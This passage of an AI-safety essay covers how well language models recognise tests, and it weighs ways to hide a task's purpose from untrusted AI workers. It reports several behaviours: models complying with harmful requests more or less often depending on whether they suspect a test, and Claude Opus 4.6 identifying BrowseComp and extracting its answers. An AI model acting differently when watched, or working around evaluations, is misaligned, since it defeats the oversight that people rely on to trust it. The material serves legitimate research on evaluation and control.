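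The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. OpenAI's score rose from 0.78 with GPT-4.1 to 0.83 with GPT-5.4, and Google's rose from 0.76 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

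These scores partly reflect the style of whichever model appears in the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, none of them tests, in which one of the same six had been the assistant. The judges' answers pointed to a test 41% of the time when the assistant was Claude Opus 4.5, 53% when it was a GPT model and 60% when it was a Gemini model. The assistant's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, when it should have explained none. The researchers could apply a partial correction to six judges, and it raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, so the uncorrected scores probably understate how well those judges can do.

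Even with a high AUROC, how confident a worker can be that a particular task is a test depends on how common tests are. A model with an AUROC of about 0.88 might flag 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks. If one task in a hundred is a test, Bayes' rule gives a flagged task only a 4% chance of being one. But for a worker trying to misbehave unobserved, the tasks it doesn't flag matter more, and only one in 400 of those would be a test. If half of all tasks were tests, one in five unflagged tasks would be a test. The regulator can therefore make a worker's judgement much less useful to the worker by testing more often, even if the worker gets no worse at recognising tests.

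### What a task is for and where it comes from

Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two tests that imitate real work, with about 20 transcripts from each. SWE-bench consists of problems in software projects, and GDPval consists of professional tasks such as building a spreadsheet.

GPT-5.4 usually identified the source of a task as a test but almost always classified its aim as practical. It answered "test" more than 89% of the time when asked whether an exchange came from a test suite or a working system, but between 0% and 5% of the time when asked, about the same transcripts, whether the motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance.

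The two answers can be consistent. A problem in SWE-bench is a software fault that somebody could really want fixed, and a model may take a question about motivation to be about the person in the text who wants the fix, rather than about whoever gave it the text. In the drug example, a worker could recognise the sentence about groups A and B as a typical statistics exercise and also believe that somebody needs the answer. Or it could be sure that the sentence came from a drug regulator but be unable to tell whether the regulator had already settled the case. Success at one of these inferences is therefore poor evidence of success at the other.

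Not every model separated the two questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "test" to both for nearly every transcript from the two benchmarks. The motivation question was not in the set chosen for Opus 4.6. The judges also disagreed about what counts as evidence. One GDPval task was to build a profit-and-loss model in a spreadsheet, and its instructions mentioned that somebody would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, on the grounds that real work gets reviewed too.

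### From whole transcripts to single questions

These results may not apply to a divided task, because the judges usually saw whole transcripts. A transcript of a coding session may run to dozens of messages and include tool outputs, error messages and the habits of a simulated user, none of which are available to a worker that sees only one subtask.

To find out why the assistant's identity mattered, Li and colleagues ran an experiment in which they cut real conversations down to the user's first message and the assistant's first reply. The judges called these exchanges tests in 57% to 72% of their answers, depending on which model had replied. When each judge wrote its own reply to the same message, the figure fell to between 39% and 49%. The experiment shows that a short, genuine request often looks like a test to a model that has been asked to decide. It included no real tests, so it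 can't show whether judges can tell short tests from short real exchanges.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, instead of relying on its answers. They built a simple probe, meaning a direction in that activity that distinguished contexts about testing from contexts about deployment. On short excerpts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the probe separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. A short prompt can therefore carry usable evidence beyond its length and punctuation, and the internal activity of a model that is now old already reflected it.

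The probe's mistakes are as relevant to the regulator as its successes. It tended to classify real users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. The question about groups A and B is a self-contained calculation with one right answer, like many benchmark problems. A worker might well suspect a test every time it received such a question and still be no better at telling the regulator's tests from its real cases.

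The clues that models report using support the same conclusion. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small open models classify single prompts and explain their answers, then had another model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations were about format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options and invented names. In models with 12 to 14 billion, about 60% were, and about 35% relied on remembering a known benchmark or on reasoning about what the questioner wanted. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer. But people who divide up a task tend to make it look formatted and artificial, in real use as well as in tests, because they strip out the context and use a standard format.

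A worker with very little context does not seem to assume that its task is real. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports on tests that varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Models whose system prompt said they were deployed still gave a 15–55% probability to being in a test. With an empty system prompt, the probability was about as high or higher. Contexts written in the style of AI researchers raised it by 13% to 27%, so a worker may grow suspicious because of the kind of person who seems to have written its question, even if it can't identify that person.

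In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of suspicion that most studies mix together: clues in the task itself and clues in the environment, such as an unconvincing user or a tool that gives odd replies. They took records of their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute working with a coding assistant, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in a simulated office where another model played the user and the tools. Then they showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

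The same models did much better when the task itself was suspicious. In another set of simulated transcripts, a model had a chance to sabotage AI safety research, and every model that judged them rated them as more test-like than real coding work. But when the tasks were ordinary and the simulation was careful, the models of late 2025 could barely tell simulated transcripts from real ones, even with a whole transcript.

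Souly and colleagues add that suspicion caused by the task does little harm to a test if the same tasks also appear in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. This supports testing the regulator's workers with old cases in the regulator's everyday wording. A worker would much more easily recognize a test that offered an obvious chance to rig a verdict.

### Suspicion that nobody asked for

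Nearly all these figures come from asking a model, more or less directly, whether something is a test. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't work this out when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, and neither they nor anyone before them has checked that.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the question may also create the suspicion it is meant to measure. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the question makes a model more suspicious of every transcript by the same amount. It can still be distorted if the question raises suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

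Models mention that a task may be a test much less often without being prompted than they can identify tests when asked, though the rate of unprompted mentions varies greatly with the material. In the scenarios from Souly and colleagues, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The scenarios ranged from sensitive work, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, to ordinary research tasks, such as improving a model's mathematical ability.

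Suspicion seems to be much rarer in training tasks. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic monitored internal patterns linked to awareness of tests and found that one class of them became active for a real reason in about one transcript in 1,000. The model sometimes suspected a test when it was stuck, in one case because a database it had to use was empty and in another because a theorem it had to prove was false. Dividing a task could accidentally cause similar suspicion, since a subtask missing a fact it needs may look broken to a worker that can't see the rest of the task.

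But a worker that never mentions a test may still have detected signs of one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal representations of six open models (7 to 49 billion parameters) with what they wrote. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts to find an internal direction for testing. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. In every model, this direction separated real chat messages from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer.

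The same models rarely mentioned tests in their answers. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from MASK, and a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The correlation between the few remarks that did appear and the internal signal stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and was mostly no better than with a random direction. However, when the researchers strengthened the signal while a model was writing, the model mentioned tests more often, so the two are connected.

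The signal was already present in models that had only been through pretraining, and the next stage of training made it clearer. That fits the idea that a worker learns what tests look like from web text. The signal may not affect how a model answers, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. The comparison also used only one source of chats and one benchmark, so some of the separation may reflect differences in subject and style that have little to do with testing. The study does show that a worker can fail to mention a test without being unaware of it, so a regulator learns rather little from finding no mention of tests in its workers' explanations.

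### From one question to the test it came from

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 went further and identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March, Anthropic slightly lowered the BrowseComp scores it had published for the model, after an improved check turned up more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

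The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two of the questions, the model worked out that it was probably in a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answers. It tried the same approach on 16 others and failed for technical reasons. On four questions, the model stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark and never gave a usable reply.

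In one case, the model considered that the question might be artificial only after it had worked through about 30 million tokens, on dozens of websites and in twelve languages, and hundreds of its searches had failed. Anthropic attributes this suspicion to the question's "extremely specific nature". The model first guessed that the question came from GAIA, another test for AI systems that use tools. It compared the question with 122 from GAIA, ruled GAIA out, and went through other benchmarks until it reached BrowseComp.

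At least at first, the model could not tell from the question alone that it was being tested. Its failed searches gave it more evidence, because a question still unanswered after hundreds of searches is unlikely to come from someone who is just curious. Its training had also given it information about such benchmarks, including some of their names. And it could check its guesses, as Julian Webb did with his fogged film.

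Search tools made the checking possible, but they also undo much of the protection an input limit is meant to provide. The ceiling on leakage depends on everything the worker observes. If the system sends a worker one of 100 possible questions and also lets it search the web, the worker can observe far more than 100 different things, so the low ceiling no longer applies. A limit on the subtask's length does not prevent this unless it also covers tool results.

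A search engine can greatly increase how much a worker infers from the question about groups A and B. Without tools, a worker can tell almost nothing about which drug is under review from the numbers 14, 3,200, 6 and 3,150. But those numbers make an excellent search term, and if the trial has been published, a single query could return its title, the name of the drug and the news that a regulator has doubts about it.

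Such behaviour was rare even in a model that had every opportunity for it. According to The Decoder, the rate was 0.24% when one copy of the model worked alone and 0.87% when a lead copy could send out others to search. The second rate may be higher only because more searching gave the model more chances to become suspicious. It is still a concern for a scheme that relies on many workers, because the lead copy could hand out its investigation in pieces, just as it handed out the original question. Anthropic did not class the behaviour as misalignment, since nobody had told the model to restrict its search. Most subtasks are much easier than these questions, and a worker that finishes its calculation in a few seconds has less reason to wonder who set it.

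### Judging the stakes

There is much less evidence on whether models can tell what would follow from a wrong answer. In one question that comes close to testing this, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether a subtly incorrect answer would be likely to harm anyone in a concrete way. Every transcript came from a test, so the right answer was always no.

For SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 always answered that a mistake would hurt nobody. For GDPval it gave that answer only 35% of the time and usually expected a mistake to hurt somebody, even though it had correctly attributed nearly all the same transcripts to a test suite. It may have answered as though the task's story were true and a client would rely on the spreadsheet. It judged the stakes separately from the origin and the motivation, and less well. The published figures cover only tests, so they don't show whether the model would notice when a mistake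 really could hurt somebody.

They also concern whether anything is at stake at all. A worker that sees only the sentence about two groups can't tell how high the stakes are in the drug review, although it could look up some of the missing facts with a search engine.

Models respond to small signs that something is or isn't real. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests that differed in a single name. One request in a pair might ask for a forged academic transcript from Stanford University, and the other for one from "Test University". All three open models they tested, each with 32 billion parameters, complied much more often when the name was invented. QwQ, for example, complied with 70% of the requests with invented names and 36% of those with real ones.

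The models may have been responding to low stakes rather than to a belief that they were in a test. A forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist can do little damage, so a model that weighs consequences has some reason to refuse the request less firmly. The distinction hardly matters for a divided task. One word changed the models' apparent estimate of the stakes, and therefore what they did, and hiding the purpose should prevent that kind of inference. A worker might treat "drug A" and a well-known brand name differently for the same reason.

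### Behaviour under a believed test

Researchers can separate the effect of a model's belief that it is being tested from the effect of the prompt's wording by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model. Abdelnabi and Salem found an internal direction that correlated with models' remarks about being tested, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it, a technique called steering. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful requests before and after steering.

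| Model | Invented name | Real name | Real name, steered towards suspecting a test | Real name, steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 70% | 36% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3 | 38% | 20% | 22% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen | 21% | 12% | 28% | 9% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when they suspected a test and a little less when they didn't, as expected of models that assume a test has no consequences. Qwen3 did twice as much harm when the suspicion was weaker, which suggests that it behaved well partly because somebody might be checking. Knowing that a worker suspects a test is therefore not enough to predict whether it will behave better or worse.

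Steering Qwen3 in either direction made it comply more often, though the increase was slight in one direction. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than changing what it believed. Steering made no significant difference when Abdelnabi and Salem used requests for written text, where a judge had to decide whether the model had complied.

Nguyen and colleagues found that an internal signal can reliably indicate a test even if steering with it barely changes behaviour. They instructed Llama 3.3 to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a short addition to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83%. Because the model had been told to underperform, these results don't show what it would do without that instruction.

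Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and included random directions for comparison. Suppressing one of four directions related to testing made the model moderately more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. The model may behave somewhat worse when it takes a situation to be real. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that wondering about tests may be part of how the model spots misuse, including in real requests.

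The model almost never misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail somebody, frame them for a crime or sabotage research, with or without suppression. This is only partly reassuring. In the blackmail scenario, suppression nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but a tool for interpreting its internal activity still found signs that it suspected a test in a fairly large share of transcripts, and that suspicion may be why it behaved well. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but they also warn that a model might hold back until it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

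Most of this work concerns requests that a well-behaved model should refuse. The regulator's worker instead receives a harmless calculation, and the worry is that it will skew the answer. The closest comparison in Anthropic's experiments is a set of practical biology questions, where a model might hide what it knows if it thinks somebody is measuring how dangerous it is. Suppressing the directions related to testing did not significantly change the model's accuracy on these questions.

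## Ways to make a subtask reveal less

A regulator that rents a finished model decides what each subtask contains, though it can't filter the model's training data. It can rewrite the text, use wording that many other tasks share, pass references to documents instead of the documents, cut the documents into pieces, or disguise the question mathematically. Methods that hide more tend to work on fewer kinds of question.

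### Removing names and rewriting style

Rewriting a subtask can stop it from sounding like the person who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a program that identifies who wrote English-language news articles and can then help hide the writer's identity. It measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words used only once, and GPT-4.1 compares these figures with those of known authors. To hide an author, the program lists the features that identified them and turns these into rewriting instructions, such as varying the sentence length or replacing a favourite technical term.

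They compared this guided rewriting with simply telling a model to paraphrase. In one test, the program had 500 earlier articles by a suspect and had to pick out the suspect's work from a set in which other people had written half the articles. Its score, from 0 to 1, falls if it misses the suspect's articles or attributes other people's articles to the suspect, and random guessing would score about 0.5. In the other test, the program had no particular suspect to check, and it succeeded if the true author was among its top three guesses.

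| Treatment of the article | Score with a suspect | Success without a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than three-quarters when the program had no suspect but made little difference when it had one. A worker that already expects questions from a certain agency's statisticians is closer to having a suspect. Guided rewriting did much better, but it removed the features this program relied on, and another reader might use different ones. When Pham and colleagues rewrote messages without such guidance, they could still link almost as many people to their earlier conversations.

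Zhang and Zhang also checked that rewriting left the meaning of the articles largely unchanged. For the regulator, this is both a strength and a limitation, because a rewritten question about heart attacks is still about heart attacks. The regulator also has to trust whoever does the rewriting, since they see the original.

Removing details can hide more than changing the style, but a worker needs some of them. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* by first having a model work out what a text is for, such as sharing information or asking for help. For each personal fact that a reader might infer, such as the writer's age or occupation, the model lists the clues that together support the inference. It removes the clues that the text can do without, and keeps or generalizes the rest.

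In a test of the method, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to infer eight facts about each of 458 people from their Reddit posts. Its overall accuracy fell from 65% on the original posts to 35% on the rewritten ones. Accuracy fell from 59% to 10% for location and from 57% to 20% for occupation, but only from 89% to 73% for gender, and it didn't fall at all for income. The rewritten posts scored 0.92 out of 1 for usefulness, a measure that combines readability, accuracy and closeness to the original. When a commercial tool masked explicit identifiers in the posts instead, the model's accuracy was 41% and the posts scored 0.83 for usefulness.

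Stricter settings of the method reduced both what the model could infer and how useful the text was. In the main test, the same model rewrote the text and made the inferences, so a stronger reader might infer more. Shen and colleagues do not claim any guarantee for the worst case.

In the question about groups A and B, the word "patients" is a clue the worker doesn't need. But the counts of 14 and 6 came from another subtask, in which a worker searched the trial's records for heart attacks. That worker has to be told to look for heart attacks, and editing can't remove a clue that the worker needs to do the task.

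### Wording that many tasks share

Instead of removing clues one at a time, the regulator can aim for a question that people with quite different purposes would also send. The subtask in the drug example might become:

> 14 out of 3,200 and 6 out of 3,150: is the difference larger than chance would explain?

The new wording drops the patients, the events and the group letters but keeps the calculation the same. A factory manager comparing faulty parts from two machines could ask the same question, and so could a shop comparing sales from two versions of a web page.

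The numbers still carry some information. Two large groups of almost equal size suggest that somebody divided them at random, as in a drug trial or a test of web pages, and the exact figures could lead a worker with a search engine to the published trial. The system can hide these too by splitting the calculation. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. Here the result is 1.76, which the last worker compares with 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. One worker could therefore divide 14 by 3,200, another could divide 6 by 3,150, others could work out the standard error, and the last would receive only this:

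> Is 1.76 greater than 1.96?

A worker that recognises 1.96 can tell that somebody is probably running a statistical test, but little else. By this point, however, a calculator could do every step, so the regulator doesn't need an untrusted worker.

A factual question can also be worded so that it could come from many different tasks. To find out what patients would take if the drug were withdrawn, the regulator might ask for the usual treatments for high blood pressure in people over 60. Students, doctors and patients all ask this. A worker higher up can then remove the drug under review from the list. The answer will fit the case less closely, because it covers everyone over 60 with high blood pressure, while the regulator cares only about people who take this drug.

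Shared wording hides the purpose only if other people send the same questions to the same worker. Suppose a model receives a million identically worded comparisons each year, and 10,000 of them come from drug regulators. If the numbers being compared don't indicate the subject, the model can be only 1% sure that any one comparison concerns a drug. But a model that works only for a drug regulator would already expect the comparison to concern a drug, so the shared wording would not hide the purpose.

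The regulator could make up for a lack of other users by sending decoys, but keeping the probability down to 1% would take 99 decoys for each real question. The decoys would also have to look real, without telltale signs such as rounded figures.

A person or program also has to translate each question into the shared wording and fit the answer back into the larger task. Whoever or whatever does this has access to both versions, so the method only reduces the number of workers who can learn about the larger task. The regulator can give this job to people or simple software it trusts.

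### Passing references instead of contents

Pointers in Ought's software let a worker pass on a document without opening it. Christiano's meta-execution builds a whole system from such references, so even the top-level question doesn't have to appear in one piece. He proposed it to make many copies of a worker more capable than one copy and harder to attack, not to keep workers ignorant.

Everything in the system is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to workers. A worker receives a message such as "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the colours stand for material the worker can't yet see. The worker decides only what should happen next and never has to make the whole decision. It can open a pointer, create a fresh worker, send a message to another worker and read the reply, or finish with an answer.

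A worker can build new questions out of pointers that it has never opened. It might ask for the smallest item in [green] according to [purple], without knowing what is on the list or what "smallest" means in this case. In the drug review, a worker might receive:

> Does [1] happen more often in [2] than in [3]?

A worker that sees only the placeholders [1], [2] and [3] could ask a second worker how often [1] occurs in [2], ask a third how often [1] occurs in [3], and compare the two numbers. It could do this without learning that [1] is a heart attack, or that [2] and [3] are the two halves of a drug trial.

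The system can even assemble its final output this way. It may ask a worker for the first character of the output, then for what remains after removing it, and so on down to yes-or-no questions, so no worker has to read the regulator's ruling from beginning to end.

Two other features limit how much information workers can accumulate. Each time a worker reads something, the system keeps a copy of the worker from before the reading and can send the next question to that copy, which doesn't know what the original read. Also, nobody can change a message once it is written, so workers can't leave notes for one another in shared documents, though they could still hide something in a reply.

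Workers are allowed to open pointers, which weakens this protection. Each worker has a budget of operations and uses one whenever it looks at something or sends a message. But the budget is meant to limit total work, and Christiano suggests something like a billion operations for the first worker. A curious worker could read everything within reach using a small fraction of that. To rely on workers' ignorance, the regulator would have to decide which pointers each worker may open, and it would need to know in advance what each of them needs to see.

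Some worker eventually has to open a reference such as [2] and read a patient's record, so references hide much more from the workers in the middle of the tree, who organise the work, than from those at the bottom, who handle the material. References also add work, because a comparison that one person could make at a glance becomes a series of messages between workers who can't see what they are comparing.

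### Cutting up the material

The workers at the bottom can at least receive smaller pieces. People who hired strangers online for small jobs had the same problem, since anyone who transcribes a recording of a business meeting also learns what it was about. In *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing*, Kajino, Baba and Kashima (2014) measured how much splitting up the material protects a secret and how much it harms the work.

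Researchers used 500 photographs of people doing one of ten things, such as cooking, fishing or playing the guitar. They wanted workers to mark the parts of each picture that contained a head without learning what the person was doing. Each worker saw only a square cut from a picture. The researchers tried squares from 50 to 300 pixels wide, and the whole pictures were at most 500 by 500. Neighbouring squares overlapped by half, so a head cut off at the edge of one would usually be complete in another.

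To measure how well squares of a given size hid the activity, they took 250 squares that contained heads and asked 50 workers to choose the activity for each from the list of ten. They then calculated how much the squares revealed using mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty. A square counted as revealing if it shifted workers' guesses in any consistent direction, even a wrong one, because someone who acts on a wrong guess can still do harm.

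Workers marked heads hardly any better when the squares were wider than about 100 pixels, but they learned more and more about the activity as the width increased to 300 pixels. The best choice was therefore a square about 100 pixels wide, which has only 4% of the area of a full-sized picture. Smaller squares would reveal less but make the marking worse.

Cutting worked this well because a head takes up little space, while recognising an activity usually takes more of the picture. Kajino and colleagues conclude that cutting works when a worker can do the task from a small piece but would need to see much more to learn the secret. They expected it to suit transcription too, because a few seconds of speech are enough to write down the words but not to learn the subject of the meeting. They didn't test this.

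Some of the regulator's subtasks need only a small piece of the material. For example, a worker can decide whether one paragraph of a medical record mentions a heart attack without seeing the rest of the trial. Other subtasks, such as deciding whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms, depend on material from across the trial, so cutting it up would remove what the worker needs. A small piece may also still reveal the secret, since a single line that gives the drug's name is as revealing as the whole file. The 2014 workers were people looking at photographs, so the piece size that worked best for them may reveal too much to a model that has read thousands of trial reports.

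Cutting also multiplies the work, since most parts of each picture went to four workers instead of one. It protects the secret only if workers don't compare their pieces. Kajino and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group of colluding workers receives two or more pieces of the same picture. If ten workers out of 1,000 collude and each picture goes to four workers chosen at random, the chance is about one in 1,900 per picture. Over 1,000 pictures, the group has roughly a 40% chance of getting multiple pieces of the same picture at least once.

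These odds mean little when all the workers in the tree are copies of one model. If the copies keep no memory and can't communicate, each has only one piece of the task. But training on the subtasks can bring all the pieces together in a single model.

### Disguising the question

For some mathematical problems, an asker can hide the question perfectly. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) studies an asker who lacks the computing power to answer a question and a helper who has the power but shouldn't learn the question. In what computer scientists call instance hiding, the asker disguises the question, gets the helper's answer to the disguised version, and uses it to work out the answer to the original.

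A standard example is the discrete logarithm. In arithmetic modulo 23, only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so 5 × 5 = 25 becomes 2. The discrete logarithm of 8 with base 5 is the power of 5 that gives 8 in this arithmetic. With a number as small as 23, anyone can find it by trial and error, but no fast method is known for ordinary computers when the numbers are very large. To find the logarithm of 8 without revealing the 8, the asker does the following:

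1. She picks a random number r from 0 to 21, say 9.
2. She works out 5⁹, which is 11 modulo 23, and multiplies it by 8. The result is 88, which leaves a remainder of 19.
3. She asks the worker for the logarithm of 19, and the worker answers 15.
4. She subtracts 9 and gets 6.

She can check this herself, since 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. The method works because multiplying a number by 5⁹ always adds 9 to its logarithm. If the subtraction gives a negative number, she adds 22, because the powers of 5 repeat after 22 steps. For example, if she had picked r = 20, the worker would have received 4 and answered 4. Since 4 − 20 = −16, adding 22 gives 6 again.

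Each of the 22 possible values of r turns the 8 into a different number from 1 to 22. The worker is therefore equally likely to see any of these numbers, whether the asker started with 8 or another number. Every likelihood ratio is 1, so the worker learns nothing about the original number from the disguised one. None of the other methods guarantees this.

But the guarantee covers only the number. The worker still knows that somebody wants a discrete logarithm, and how large the numbers are. Some widely used encryption depends on discrete logarithms being hard to find, so a worker asked to find one for numbers hundreds of digits long may well guess that somebody is trying to break a code, though it can't tell whose.

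### Why the disguise does not extend to ordinary questions

Few problems allow this trick. Arrighi and Salvail write in *Blind quantum computation* that the schemes known for ordinary computers exploit "specific algebraic properties of particular functions". They note that researchers had found such a scheme for discrete logarithms but not for another problem important in code-breaking, splitting a number into its prime factors.

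Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian also proved that a large class of problems almost certainly has no such scheme. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Many kinds of timetabling are NP-hard. According to the summary of the theorem in *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), an asker with limited computing power can't use a single helper to compute an NP-hard function while hiding everything except the length of the question, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of increasingly difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that each class is larger than the one before. *Universal blind quantum computation* (2008) states that the theorem applies even if the asker uses random numbers and exchanges many messages with the helper.

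Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues (2017) explain in *Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation* that any yes-or-no function an asker can hide in this way must belong to the restricted class NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly. If an NP-hard function belonged to this class, every level of the polynomial hierarchy above the third would equal the third.

The theorem concerns a single helper, and several helpers can do more. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* reports that two helpers are enough for any yes-or-no function if they never communicate. If they may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during the work, one helper for each bit of the question is enough.

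That second case is closer to a tree of workers, because copies of one model share everything they learned in training. The question about groups A and B has 120 characters, or 960 bits at 8 bits each, so the regulator would need 960 workers for one small comparison. The method also assumes that each worker can compute any function exactly.

Ordinary language causes difficulties before any of these theorems apply. The trick with logarithms needs a way to turn any question into a random-looking one, and a fixed rule for converting its answer back into the answer to the original. Suppose the question is whether a doctor's report describes a side effect of the drug. No known operation would turn the report into an unrelated text, such as a recipe, so that a judgement about the recipe reveals the right judgement about the report. The report's meaning depends on its particular words, so scrambling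 them to remove the clues also removes the information needed to answer the question.

Simple questions sometimes have a little of the structure that the trick needs. The regulator could toss a coin to decide which group comes first, ask whether the first group's rate is higher or lower than the second's by more than chance would explain, and reverse the answer if the toss swapped the groups. The order would then not reveal which group took the drug. But the worker would still see the numbers, and might guess that the group with the higher rate took the drug, because people rarely hold a safety review for a drug whose users had fewer heart attacks.

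### Running the model under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, seems to offer a way round these problems. It lets a company run a program on encrypted data without being able to read the data. Its security relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, so the theorem about NP-hard functions does not rule it out. In principle, the regulator could encrypt its question, have the company run a language model on the encrypted text, and decrypt the answer.

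Homomorphic encryption hides the question from the company running the model but not from the model. Aaronson and colleagues define such a scheme as one in which encrypting an input x, running a program f on the encrypted version and decrypting the result gives exactly f(x). Here f is the language model, so the decrypted answer is the one the model would have given to the plain text.

The function f includes everything the model does with its input. Suppose the model would recognise a drug review from the plain question and slant its answer to protect the drug. Under encryption, it carries out the same steps on scrambled data, and the regulator decrypts the same slanted answer. If the model would have behaved better because it suspected a test, it will also do so under encryption.

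In instance hiding, by contrast, the worker that finds the logarithm of 19 never computes anything from the number 8, because the disguise changes the question it answers. Encryption leaves the question the same and only limits who else can read it. It would still protect the regulator's confidential figures from the company, but the company could no longer monitor what its model was doing with them.

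### The pieces that matter most

All these methods work best on questions that could belong to many different tasks, and a drug review doesn't depend mainly on such questions. "Is 1.76 greater than 1.96?" reveals almost nothing about its purpose, but the regulator could have answered it without help. The ruling depends much more on whether a pattern in doctors' reports is a real warning, whether the drug could plausibly cause heart attacks, and whether its benefits justify the risk. These questions take skill and judgement to answer, and they are hard to ask without revealing that somebody is assessing a drug. A worker that wanted to influence the ruling could also do far more damage through its answers to them.

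One proposal is to give possibly untrustworthy models only those pieces of AI safety research that they can't recognise as such. In December 2025, a critic objected on a forum that this would not help with hard parts that are characteristic of the work, and the proposer agreed.

The regulator could give the revealing pieces to people it trusts. In Ought's imagined tree, where each worker has 100 assistants, the top two levels contain only 101 of about a million workers. At 15 minutes each, trusted people could do the work of those 101 in about 25 hours. But this works only if the revealing questions are near the top. A doctor's report about one patient who died is at the bottom of the tree. There may be thousands of such reports, and each takes medical knowledge to judge. The worker also can't say whether the drug caused the death without being told that the patient was taking it.

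## What is lost when workers do not know the purpose

Honest workers may do worse work if the regulator hides the purpose of its review from them. Even to answer the question about groups A and B, they must make a choice that depends on the purpose. The usual test, which gave a probability of about 8%, checks for a difference between the two rates in either direction. A regulator that had decided beforehand to look only for extra heart attacks among patients on the drug could test only for a higher rate in group A. That would halve the probability to about 4%, which would count as significant.

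A statistician who knew the purpose of the answer would ask which test the regulator wanted, or report the results of both. A worker that has only the one sentence will probably run the usual test and answer "no". The regulator can name the test in the subtask, but only if somebody realises in advance that the choice matters.

### Work that does not split up

Some abilities depend on seeing something whole. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has questioned Christiano closely about his scheme, gave the example of translation. People who have read many English sentences alongside their French translations learn to translate, but they may not be able to explain how. They can use what they know only by translating, so they can't write it down as steps for other workers to follow.

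Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting the loss. No translator would see the whole sentence, so the translation would be worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. A dictionary translates the French word *avocat* as both "lawyer" and "avocado", and a worker who sees only that word can't choose between them.

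He thought this might be acceptable if the workers could still reason well enough together to use outside expertise, including that of human translators. He also saw some hope of recovering lost abilities through a game, of which he had played three rounds, where two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about the angle between two lines, and so on down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. He believed an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of workers could therefore classify pictures. But the debaters know what the whole picture looks like, while workers in a tree that starts from single pixels would have to discover the ears themselves.

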